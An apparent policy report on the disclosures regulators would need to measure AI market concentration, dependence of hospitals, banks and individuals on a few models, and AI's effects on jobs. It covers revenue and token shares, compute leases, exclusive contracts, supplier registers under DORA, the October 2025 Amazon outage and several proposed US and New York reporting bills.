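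Annualised revenue causes a separate error by exaggerating the size of a fast-growing firm. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* explains that both companies multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, except that Anthropic multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12. Anthropic earned $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Multiplying the second quarter's revenue by four gives $46 billion, while doubling the half-year total gives $33 billion. Actual revenue for a fixed quarter is a better basis for market shares.

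Developers also need to report revenue by product, whereas the state laws use a group-wide figure. Even then, some AI revenue would be hard to identify because the AI is not sold separately. Google puts summaries written by its Gemini model at the top of search results and shows advertisements with them, so the income appears as advertising revenue. Microsoft builds language models into its office software. For such products, regulators would have to accept estimates of AI revenue or rely on other measures.

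Finally, measured concentration depends on which products are counted as part of the market. The most capable models might form one market and cheaper models another, as Vipra and Korinek's analysis implies, while a hospital may see only a few approved medical products as alternatives. Firms benefit from a broad definition, since a firm that makes 60 per cent of AI sales to hospitals may make only 5 per cent of all AI sales. The authority should therefore collect sales by product, type of customer and country, and define the markets itself.

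### Volume of use

Counting use captures products that customers get free or as part of a bundle. The usual unit is the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. Without reports from companies, outsiders have to rely on weak substitutes. Vipra and Korinek based their 2023 chatbot market shares on estimated website visits. Microsoft's chatbot was part of the Bing search engine, so they had to estimate its use from the rise in Bing's traffic since January. Website visits also exclude use by businesses that connect their own software directly to a model.

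Market shares measured by tokens can be very different from shares measured by revenue. Suppose one developer sells 10 billion tokens at $10 per million and another sells 100 billion at $1 per million. Each earns $100,000, or half the market's revenue, but the cheaper developer has 91 per cent of the volume. Revenue is a better guide to which developers have money for their next model, while volume is a better guide to whose models people use.

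Token counts are hard to compare across models, however, because models divide text differently, and one that reasons at length before answering may use many times more tokens than another for the same question. An inefficient model could therefore look popular. Reports should give the number of active customers alongside the token counts, and separate the tokens customers send from those the model produces. They should also list the developer's internal use separately, because running thousands of copies of a model for research uses tokens but doesn't reflect customer demand.

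### Computing capacity owned and rented

Computing capacity gives an earlier indication than current sales of who could train and serve the next generation of models. One cloud company told the FTC that the quality of AI results was "mostly constrained" by the computing power available for training. If two developers controlled most of the suitable chips, rivals could fall behind well before it showed in the sales figures.

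The distinction between owned and rented capacity matters because a developer may rent from a competitor. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, which sells its own models, and from SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of SpaceX. It also plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). If the authority counted only what developers own, Anthropic would look minor. Counting every server for both its owner and the developer renting it would count most of Anthropic's capacity twice.

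Spending commitments are a poor substitute for a count of machines. Published totals of the commitments in Anthropic's S-1 vary widely, and much of the difference comes from what each total includes. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases. Kahn gives at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with chip leases included. Forlini gives up to $567 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives roughly $800 billion.

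Some commitments also bind the company more firmly than others. According to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina 2026), an earlier draft of the prospectus listed at least $518 billion in commitments over a decade, about 80 per cent of which Anthropic either could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. The draft included $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $161 billion in equipment leases tied to the chip company Broadcom. Agreements with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, were easier to leave. Adding these together as if they were equally certain would exaggerate how much capacity Anthropic will control.

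A useful report would state how many chips of each type a developer had running on a fixed date, who owned them, and when the developer's right to use them ends. It should also separate the computing capacity used for research from the capacity used to serve customers. Two developers with equal capacity are in different positions if one can use most of it for its next model and the other needs nearly all of it for existing customers.

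### Exclusive contracts

Contracts can keep rivals out of a market even when several firms have similar sales. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed the arrangement in 2023. Other cloud companies could not win that work by offering a lower price. An authority should therefore ask for the terms of exclusive agreements, including their length, their value and how either side can end them.

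Some contract clauses have an effect similar to exclusivity without using the word "exclusive", so a search for that word would miss them. The FTC found at least one partnership in which the developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud, or offer its direct customers substantially better models than those available there. The developer could still sell elsewhere, but it had lost one way of attracting customers away from its partner.

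Minimum spending commitments can also discourage developers from switching cloud companies. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference", Anthropic wrote in the draft prospectus. Suppose a developer has promised to spend at least $10 billion a year with one cloud company and wants to move $2 billion of that work to a cheaper rival. The contract permits the move, but the developer would still owe the first company the $2 billion and would have to pay the rival too, so its total bill would rise.

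A developer's contracts with its own customers can also show whether rivals are able to compete for them. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, which is good for competition. But the company has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals with fixed minimum payments. As of June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to earn, slightly less than its revenue for the second quarter. If contracted revenue grew much faster than sales, that would be an early sign that rivals were losing the chance to compete for those customers.

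Companies can also have good reasons to sign long contracts. A cloud company may not build an expensive data centre without a guaranteed tenant, and a customer may prefer a fixed price. An exclusive agreement with a small developer may hardly affect anyone else, so the authority has to read the terms together with the market shares.

### Shareholdings between competitors and suppliers

The HHI treats every firm as independent, but many AI firms are not. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic with computing power, resell its models and own part of it. Google also competes with Anthropic. Suppose developer C in the earlier example buys a stake in developer A. The index would stay at 3,750 if the stake had no effect, and rise to about 5,140 if A and C acted as a single firm. The effect of most shareholdings lies between these extremes and can't be determined from sales figures alone.

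The value of an owner's stake is a poor guide to its control over a company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's business partners hold most of the Class N shares, which carry the same economic rights as ordinary shares but usually no votes. A table ranking owners by the value of their shares would put Amazon and Google near the top and omit the founders' share, because it has no monetary value.

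A shareholder without votes may still affect competition. Google profits when Anthropic does well, so it has somewhat less to gain from taking Anthropic's customers. Funding terms can also give an investor influence. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets and that Amazon's stake is capped at 12 per cent. Firms should therefore report votes, board seats, rights to advance notice and funding conditions along with the percentage they own.

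Investments can also distort sales figures. The FTC describes "circular spending", in which a developer has to spend much of a cloud company's investment on that company's services. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer that must spend $8 billion of it on the cloud company's services, the cloud company's sales grow by $8 billion, all of it money the company supplied itself. An authority that measures shares of the cloud market should see these sales separately.

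### The share of sales to the largest customers

Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of about $4.6 billion, according to Dina. The draft prospectus, as Reuters reported it, did not make clear who they were. Each large customer's share of revenue shows how much bargaining power buyers have. A developer that earns an eighth of its income from one customer will find it hard to refuse that customer a discount, however large the developer's market share.

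The figure is misleading when the customer is itself a reseller or an application provider, because one account may represent thousands of businesses, as in the earlier IBM example. The accounting choice on which OpenAI and Anthropic differ may also matter, since a developer that treats the cloud company as the seller may also list it as the customer. A developer could report the name of each of its ten largest customers, the customer's share of sales and whether the customer resells the model. It could report these details in confidence, because publishing them could help firms collude.

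### What compulsory powers have brought out

The FTC has already compelled companies to disclose some of these facts. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it require written answers about a company's business and its relations with other companies. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. It received answers until September and published a staff report in January 2025.

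The internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw the cloud company's investment and the developer's promise to buy cloud services as linked, although at least one cloud company had said publicly that these were separate decisions. One cloud company listed the chance of a large spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Staff also found that the partnerships gave cloud companies access to sensitive business information, including developers' finances and figures on customer use and revenue. Cloud companies can therefore get sales information about their rivals that the public authority cannot.

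The published report is much less useful to anyone outside the agency. Staff removed or combined confidential details, so a reader cannot tell which partnership contained the clause on equal treatment of models. The report covers only three partnerships and includes no market share calculations. Two of the agency's commissioners dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The study took a year, during which the market changed considerably.

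Section 6(b) also allows the FTC to demand "annual or special" reports. This wording appears to let the agency turn its one-off study into a regular collection of sales, capacity and ownership data without a new law. A statute would still make the collection more secure, because later commissioners could otherwise end it.

British and EU authorities examined some of the same partnerships under merger law. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. The European Commission had reached a similar conclusion in 2024. Merger law covers acquisitions of one firm by another, so it may not cover an arrangement that ties a developer to a single supplier. A disclosure law would have the same gap if it copied the merger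 test, so it should apply to large investments and supply contracts whether or not they give anyone control.

### What a share sale brought out

Anthropic's S-1 disclosed more financial detail than the FTC report did, because securities law requires companies to inform their investors. The filing lists suppliers, the size of commitments and who controls the votes. But because it was written for investors in one company, it has no equivalent figures for rivals, so readers cannot calculate market share from it.

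Securities filings also give an incomplete picture of business ties. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November with everything its partners had filed with the US securities regulator in 2026. Of 18 ties, four were named in both the prospectus and the partner's filings, eight only in the prospectus, four only in the partner's filings and two in neither. Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company, but the relationship was named only in Akamai's filings. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differed by $15.7 billion.

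An authority that collected reports from both sides could question any relationship that only one side listed. If each contract had a common reference number, the authority could match the reports automatically.

The other weakness is that accounts can arrive late. Anthropic began selling its models in 2023, but the public first saw a full set of its accounts in October 2026. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) blame late disclosure on rules that let private companies raise vast sums without public filings, including changes that Congress made in 2012. They propose public reporting standards for companies that raise money from the public on a large scale, and annual reports that discuss reliance on suppliers of models, chips and cloud services. The public would then see private developers' accounts sooner. The authority would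 still have to collect sales figures on a common basis, since the figures of two companies that follow the same accounting rules can differ by $20 billion.

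## What to report to reveal dependence on a few AI systems

Sales figures show which developers are large. To work out what would happen to customers if one of those developers' models failed, an authority also needs to know what each customer uses the model for and how long it would take to replace.

### Heavy use and dependence

Heavy users of an AI system depend on it only if losing it would cause serious harm and they could not replace it in time. A retailer might have a model write a million product descriptions a month, yet be able to stop for weeks with little harm. A hospital might use the same model only 50 times a day, to flag scans that show possible strokes, where an hour's delay can leave a patient disabled. Ranking users by volume would put the retailer far above the hospital.

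The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, surveyed 196 firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the firms rated only about 7 per cent of their AI systems as highly important. Outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of all the systems but 53 per cent of the highly important ones, up from 35 per cent in 2024. An authority that counted every system equally would understate how much these firms rely on outside suppliers.

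A system can also become harder to replace while its use stays flat, because the people who used to do the work lose practice or leave. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth of a type that can become cancer in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics adopted the tool and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall. It still suggests that an authority should accept manual work by staff as a backup plan only if it has been tested recently.

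### Why shared models make failures coincide

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations use the same algorithm to make decisions. An outage then stops all of them at once. They may also make the same mistakes about the same people. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject about one qualified applicant in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all follow one model's decisions, all three will reject one in ten. Each employer's error rate is 10 per cent either way, so none of them could detect the problem from its own records.

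*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed mathematically that employers can lose too. In its model, firms take turns hiring from one pool of applicants, and each firm either makes its own ranking or uses a shared algorithm. Even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own ranking, the firms can make worse hires overall when they all use it, because the second firm takes the next name on the same list instead of getting a fresh assessment. This happens only under certain conditions, but it means that a choice that makes sense for each firm can leave all of them worse off.

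Switching some firms to other models does less to prevent shared errors than one might expect. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-choice question would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

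A count of the different models used in a sector can therefore exaggerate how varied its decisions are. The count is still useful for assessing the risk of outages, since two models with similar errors may run on separate servers, so one can replace the other if it fails. It should include every use of a model, because the European Central Bank found that institutions can share risks even when they use the same technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

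### What each measure shows

Hosts could report usage by industry mostly from their billing records, using the standard codes that statistical offices assign to businesses. Customer counts matter more here than volume, because knowing that 140 of a country's 200 hospitals use a model is much more informative than knowing that hospitals sent it 3 billion tokens. Industry codes describe the customer, not the task, so a hospital's code covers both the tool that reads its scans and the one that drafts its newsletter. To avoid the misclassification in the earlier IBM example, application providers would also have to report the industries of their own customers.

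Usage by region can refer to the user's location or the server's, and a report should give both. Users' locations show which places would suffer in a failure, and server locations show which places rely on the same data centre. Hosts know where their servers are but may not know where the users are, because a chain of 40 hospitals may send all its requests through one head office. Regions with more use are also not necessarily more dependent. If a city's 30 hospitals use AI to save time, and a rural district's only hospital uses it because it has no radiologist, the city will have far more use even though the rural hospital is more dependent.

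Downtime is the easiest measure for hosts to supply. A host that promises 99.9 per cent availability can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Software can handle 43 separate one-minute outages by retrying, but a single 43-minute outage may stop a clinic from working. Hosts should therefore list each outage, with its start time, its length, and the models and regions affected. Stein and colleagues note the objection that competition already pushes hosts to keep downtime low, but point out that the FCA monitors the uptime of payment companies, which also have commercial reasons to avoid outages.

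The more serious weakness of downtime is that it measures reliability rather than dependence. People may depend most on a system that almost never fails, because nobody practises working without it. Downtime also omits planned withdrawals. A developer that retires a model on schedule has no outage to report, even though every product built on that model has to change.

The time needed to switch to another model comes closest to measuring dependence, and it is the hardest figure to obtain. Hosts cannot observe it. Application providers and deployers can estimate it, but they are guessing until someone tests it. Redirecting requests may take minutes, but the provider then has to check that the new model's answers are good enough, and a medical product may need fresh approval. A report should give the date and result of the last switching test, or state that there has been none.

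Switching times that are accurate for each customer can still mislead an authority about the whole sector. Suppose three models handle 60, 25 and 15 per cent of a sector's requests, and the hosts of the two smaller ones have spare capacity for another 10 per cent of the sector's requests. Every customer of the largest model has tested its backup and truthfully reports that it can switch within an hour. If the largest model fails, all its customers try to switch at once, and the hosts can handle only a sixth of their requests. To foresee this, an authority would need hosts' reports of spare computing capacity as well as customers' switching times.

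Finally, an authority needs a list of which products run on which models. Application providers and hosts can supply this together. The list should include each model's version, its host and any backup, because some products route each request to one of several models. Application providers that run open-weight models on their own machines would have to report which models their products use themselves. The list does not show how much people need each product.

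Stein and Dunlop suggest that regulators could use such data to classify models that are widely built into critical industries as posing systemic risk under the EU's AI Act, which would bring stricter duties. The Act's focus on advanced capabilities could make this difficult.

### Five hospital products, one model

Suppose five companies sell software that reads medical scans, and every hospital in a country uses one of the five products.

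| Product | Share of hospitals | Model | Host | Time to switch models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1 | X | 1 hour |
| B | 25% | 1 | X | 2 days |
| C | 20% | 1 | Y | 3 weeks |
| D | 15% | 1 | Y | 6 months |
| E | 10% | 2 | X | 2 days |

The HHI by product is 30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10², or 2,250, equivalent to about 4.4 equal suppliers. But four of the five products run on model 1, so the shares by model are 90 and 10 per cent, and the HHI is 90² + 10², or 8,200, equivalent to 1.2 equal suppliers. The shares by host are 65 and 35 per cent, and the HHI is 5,450. The authority needs both the model and host figures, because a faulty update to model 1 would reach 90 per cent of hospitals and a failure at host X would reach 65 per cent.

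The HHI still measures only concentration, so to measure dependence the authority has to compare switching times with how long a hospital can manage without the software. Suppose doctors can read routine scans by hand for three days before patients come to harm. If the developer withdrew model 1, products A and B would be working again within three days, but C and D would not, so 35 per cent of hospitals depend on the model for routine scans. For emergency scans that can wait only an hour, product B would also be too slow, and the figure rises to 60 per cent.

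Suppose the health ministry surveys hospitals to learn this. Each hospital truthfully names the product it bought, and the ministry calculates an HHI of 2,250. Some hospitals might also name the model, if their supplier has told them. But the hosts can see that four products send their requests to model 1. Once the application providers add how many hospitals use each product, the ministry can calculate model 1's 90 per cent share.

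Existing surveys of buyers have the same weakness. Wraight reports that in the Bank and FCA's survey, 77 per cent of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed themselves, but only 24 per cent said so of systems from outside suppliers. For outside systems, 81 per cent relied on contracts and the supplier's assurances. Results also vary with who answers. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites one survey in which 21 per cent of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI and another, by the Bank and the FCA, in which around 75 per cent of financial firms had.

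A survey can do better by asking firms which models they use. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76 per cent of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57 per cent Google's and 35 per cent Anthropic's, so at least 33 per cent must use both OpenAI's and Google's. These percentages do not show whether a firm using both could replace one with the other, or whether each does a separate job that would stop if the model failed. They may also miss models built into software that firms buy from other companies.

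### Supplier registers in finance

Financial regulators have come closest to collecting this information. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. National authorities had to send these registers to the EU's three financial supervisors (the ESAs) by 30 April 2025, according to *The ESAs announce timeline to collect information* (European Securities and Markets Authority, 2024).

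The standard form for the register is a useful model for an AI disclosure law. For services that support critical functions, a firm must state how easily it could replace the supplier, whether it has an exit plan, and how badly an interruption would affect it. It must also list each supplier's important subcontractors. If a bank's fraud software runs on an AI developer's model, the bank can name the developer on the form, provided that the software company tells the bank who the developer is.

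ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the supervisors used the registers to identify critical suppliers. They designated 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) lists the criteria as systemic importance, involvement in essential financial activities and the availability of alternatives, so they cover both parts of dependence. A lead overseer can inspect a critical supplier, demand information from it and issue recommendations. Clancy and Pielichata's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026) reports that these powers may be weaker in practice over American companies, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

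OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. The regime already covers some AI use indirectly, because banks can use Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's through Microsoft's. The overseer can question these cloud providers about outages, but the developers decide when to update or retire the models.

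Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could hit many financial firms at once. The Treasury designates them, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them. In July 2026 the Treasury designated the first four, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that it added five more in November: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Oversight covers only specific services that the financial system relies on, and the government expects the list to stay short.

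That may change, since the Bank of England has told Parliament's Treasury Committee that a group of regulators and firms is working on concentration among outside model providers. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposes indicators they could use, covering how critical AI services are, how concentrated their suppliers are and how easily firms could replace them. It was published by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies. The FSB found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring, and that data gaps and differing definitions made monitoring harder. It cannot compel firms to report, so the indicators will only have an effect if national authorities adopt them.

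The evidence so far mostly concerns technology suppliers in general. The first annual report on incidents under DORA traced a third of technology failures to outside suppliers, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). In France, 60 per cent of serious incidents have a direct or indirect link to outside suppliers, Denis Beau of the French central bank told the Paris conference (reported in První zprávy's *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?*, 2026). The two figures may differ partly because Beau included indirect links.

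DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the three largest suppliers accounted for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships in the Bank and FCA's survey. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024), the three largest cloud providers made up 73 per cent of the cloud providers that firms named in the 2024 survey, while the three largest model providers made up only 44 per cent of the model providers named. But these figures count relationships, so a small broker's chatbot trial can count as much as a large bank's fraud detection.

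### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Such reporting could have revealed in advance the dependencies that an outage at Amazon Web Services exposed on 20 October 2025. In Amazon's Northern Virginia data centres, a fault in the software that maintains internet addresses for one of its databases made the database unreachable. Other Amazon services that relied on the database then failed, and full recovery took about 15 hours. Customers of the British banks Lloyds and Halifax had trouble reaching their accounts, the UK tax authority's website had problems, and the AI search service Perplexity went down.

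The EU's supervisors had received the registers by the time of the outage, so they could have listed the financial firms that bought services from Amazon and identified which of them could not easily replace it. They designated Amazon as critical a month later. Britain's rules had been in force since January 2025, but the Treasury had not yet designated any company, and the chair of the Treasury Committee asked ministers why they had not designated Amazon.

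A register of contracts might still not have shown that services used in Britain relied on machines in Virginia, which was the most important fact. A bank can choose to store its data in London without knowing that its supplier's login system depends on a database elsewhere. Only the host knows this, so hosts should report which of their services and regions depend on one another. Amazon's earlier downtime figures would have helped little, because a good record does not show how many services would fail together.

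Advance reports would have helped the authorities prepare for the outage, though they would not have prevented the fault, which Amazon's engineers had missed. The authorities could have made banks test whether customers could still pay without Amazon's Virginia servers, and they would have known whom to contact on the morning of the outage. If Perplexity and its competitors had listed their hosts, the authorities could have prepared for AI outages in the same way. První zprávy cites further outages, at Google Cloud in October 2026 and at Microsoft in November, as signs of the financial sector's vulnerability. These outages suggest that such preparation is still worthwhile.

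### People who rely on AI for advice or company

Hours of use are also a poor measure of how much individuals depend on an AI system for advice or companionship. A programmer who spends all day with a chatbot may be able to switch to a competitor's in minutes, while someone who talks to one for 20 minutes each night about a bereavement may feel that no other chatbot could replace it. Such dependence becomes a structural risk when millions of people rely on the same product, because its developer can change all their conversations with one update.

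In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they felt they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. A count of GPT-4o's users would not have distinguished people who were attached to it from those who had never changed the setting.

Developers have published some relevant figures. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified 2.9 per cent of conversations as seeking emotional support or advice, with companionship and roleplay together under 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about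 1.2 million people. Readers cannot use these figures to compare the two products, because Anthropic reported shares of conversations and OpenAI reported a share of users.

A law could make both companies use the same definition and report the number of people affected. Application providers could also report how use is spread across age groups and how many hours the heaviest 1 per cent of users spend on their applications. They can produce these figures with automated tools, so that no official reads anyone's conversations.

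None of these figures would show whether the product harms people. Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found that those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, so the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. An authority would have to survey users to learn how replaceable a chatbot is, for example by asking whether they have anyone else to turn to and how they would cope if the service closed for a month.

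SB 243, a 2025 California law on companion chatbots, already requires operators to report a related count. Each year, starting in July 2027, they must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. The count covers only emergencies, so it would not include someone who has stopped seeing friends and confides only in a chatbot but never mentions suicide.

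## What to report to reveal the automation of work and of AI research

A developer can count the invoices its model processes, but it cannot see whether its customers then employ fewer clerks. Employers know how many clerks they have, but they may not know, or want to admit, how much AI contributed to any change in that number. Government statisticians can track the loss of clerical jobs across the economy but may not learn what caused it.

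### Four bills on AI and jobs

The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), from Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd, would collect usage data from companies that offer AI systems. Two other bills would collect data from employers. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Warner and Senator Josh Hawley, would make large employers and federal agencies tell the Department of Labor how AI has affected their jobs (MacKenzie, *New AI Bill Gathers Data on AI's Jobs Impact*). New York's AI Labor Information Act would require similar reports from employers in that state. *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (Kelly, 2026) proposes better government surveys.

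The three federal bills are still proposals and will lapse with the current Congress in January. New York's bill passed both houses of the state legislature in June, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026), but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by early September, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) appeared.

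| | Warner–Budd | Warner–Hawley | New York | AI DATA Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the data | AI companies and business customers that volunteer | Listed companies, federal agencies, and private firms that the Labor Department adds by rule | Listed companies and firms with more than 50 employees that do business in the state | Businesses and individuals that answer government surveys |
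| Data items | Shares of interactions by type of task, by place and by adult age range; changes over time | Layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining due to AI | Workers displaced, hours cut, jobs and hours added, and posts not refilled because of AI; also the firm's aims, human oversight, use of sensitive personal data and risk controls | Vacancies, hires, quits and layoffs; how people spend their time; people's careers; AI adoption and its effects on staff |
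| Timing | Whenever a participant chooses, with data at least 91 days old | Quarterly | Yearly | Varies by survey; AI questions quarterly for ten years |
| Status | Proposed | Proposed | Passed; unsigned in early September 2026 | Proposed |

Kelly's bill would mostly protect existing surveys. They include the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, which counts vacancies, hires and departures, and the National Longitudinal Surveys, which follow the same people for years. Some of these surveys have no explicit basis in statute, which makes them easier for a government to drop. The bill's main addition is to require the Census Bureau to ask businesses about AI every quarter. The Departments of Labor and Commerce would combine the results with other federal data in an annual report.

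Another Senate bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, combines these approaches. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), it would add questions to federal surveys, encourage companies to share data on their use of AI, and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

### Voluntary reports from developers

Under the Warner–Budd bill, a company that offers a general-purpose AI system could tell the Bureau of Labor Statistics how its users' interactions divide among broad tasks such as writing, coding, research and translation. The Bureau would pool the submissions in a public database that does not identify the contributors.

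A law should require companies to report total use as well as shares of use, because shares do not show scale. If clerical tasks made up 5 per cent of interactions in two successive years while total use doubled, the share would stay at 5 per cent even though AI was doing twice as much clerical work. A company could report growth in volume under the bill's item on changes over time, but the bill does not clearly require it.

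The bill expressly makes submission voluntary for every company. In its findings, the sponsors describe data sharing as something government should encourage, and one of the bill's stated purposes is to protect confidential business information and competition.

The bill bars companies that do take part from submitting personal data, trade secrets, or performance data about a particular employer or customer. It also bars them from submitting anything they have promised to keep private in a contract or in their own published policies. This last ban could be the most damaging, because developers help to write those contracts. A developer that promised its business customers never to share even aggregated statistics about them would have to leave those customers out, and the database would then cover mainly consumers.

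Under the 91-day rule, a company could not submit its figures for the end of March until the end of June. The delay makes the figures less useful to competitors but does little harm to research on employment, which usually changes over months or years. A company's first submission would cover the previous two years, so the Bureau would soon have a trend to study.

The bill bars federal agencies from drawing an adverse inference from a company's decision not to take part. The Labor Department could not, for example, treat a developer's absence as a sign that its products were replacing workers. The only enforcement provision lets the department ask a court for an order against a participant that knowingly and wilfully misrepresents its data.

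OpenAI supports the bill, though it would require very little of the company. The case for making reports compulsory is that companies with awkward figures have the most reason to stay out. For example, one developer might have half of all use, with two others sharing the rest. If clerical tasks make up 20 per cent of the largest developer's interactions and 5 per cent of the others', the true average is 12.5 per cent, but without the largest developer the database will show 5 per cent. Compulsory reports would also help to protect confidentiality, because if only two companies contributed, each could work out its rival's figures by subtracting its own from the total.

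A compulsory version would need to set a minimum size for providers, because the bill's definition covers small start-ups as well as OpenAI. It would also have to override contracts that forbid sharing, at least for statistics that go to the Bureau in confidence. A voluntary scheme could begin sooner and give the Bureau time to test its task categories, but it could not produce reliable national totals.

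### Ten clerical posts

A privately owned wholesaler in Buffalo, New York, with 200 employees starts using an AI tool to process orders and invoices. Over the next year, ten of its clerks retire or leave for other jobs, and the firm does not replace them. The firm has laid nobody off, but ten people it would have hired have to look for work elsewhere.

Under Warner–Budd, the developer of the underlying model could report that users in the Buffalo area were using it more for some broad type of task. One wholesaler's requests would be too few to notice, but the same change at thousands of firms might be noticeable. The database would not include the ten posts, because the developer would not know about them. If the wholesaler bought the tool from an application provider, the developer might not even know where the work was done.

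Warner–Hawley has an item for posts that employers leave unfilled because of AI, so the wholesaler would report ten such posts and no layoffs. However, it is not a listed company, so it would have to report only if the Labor Department extended the duty to private firms of its size.

New York's bill would cover the wholesaler. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) lists "positions eliminated because businesses chose not to refill them" among what employers would have to report. The state would then publish the results by industry, region and business size. The ten posts would appear under wholesale trade in western New York, but readers could not tell that they were clerical unless the state also asked employers for occupations.

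Both bills depend on the employer's opinion of why the posts were cut. If the wholesaler's sales also fell that year, its managers might believe that six of the ten posts would have been cut anyway. They could honestly report ten, four or none, depending on how they read "because of AI". New York has had discouraging results with a simpler question. Since March 2025 the state has asked employers that give notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if automation was a cause. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that about 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked it. AI may have played no part in those layoffs, but employers also have good reason not to tick the box, because doing so invites bad publicity and brings them no benefit.

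Government surveys might not include the wholesaler. If the turnover survey did, it would record ten departures, no layoffs and no vacancies, since the firm was not recruiting. The Census Bureau's questions might reveal that the firm used AI and had reduced its staff as a result, but probably not by how many or in which jobs. Surveys that follow individuals could detect young people taking longer to find their first office job, which employers' reports miss.

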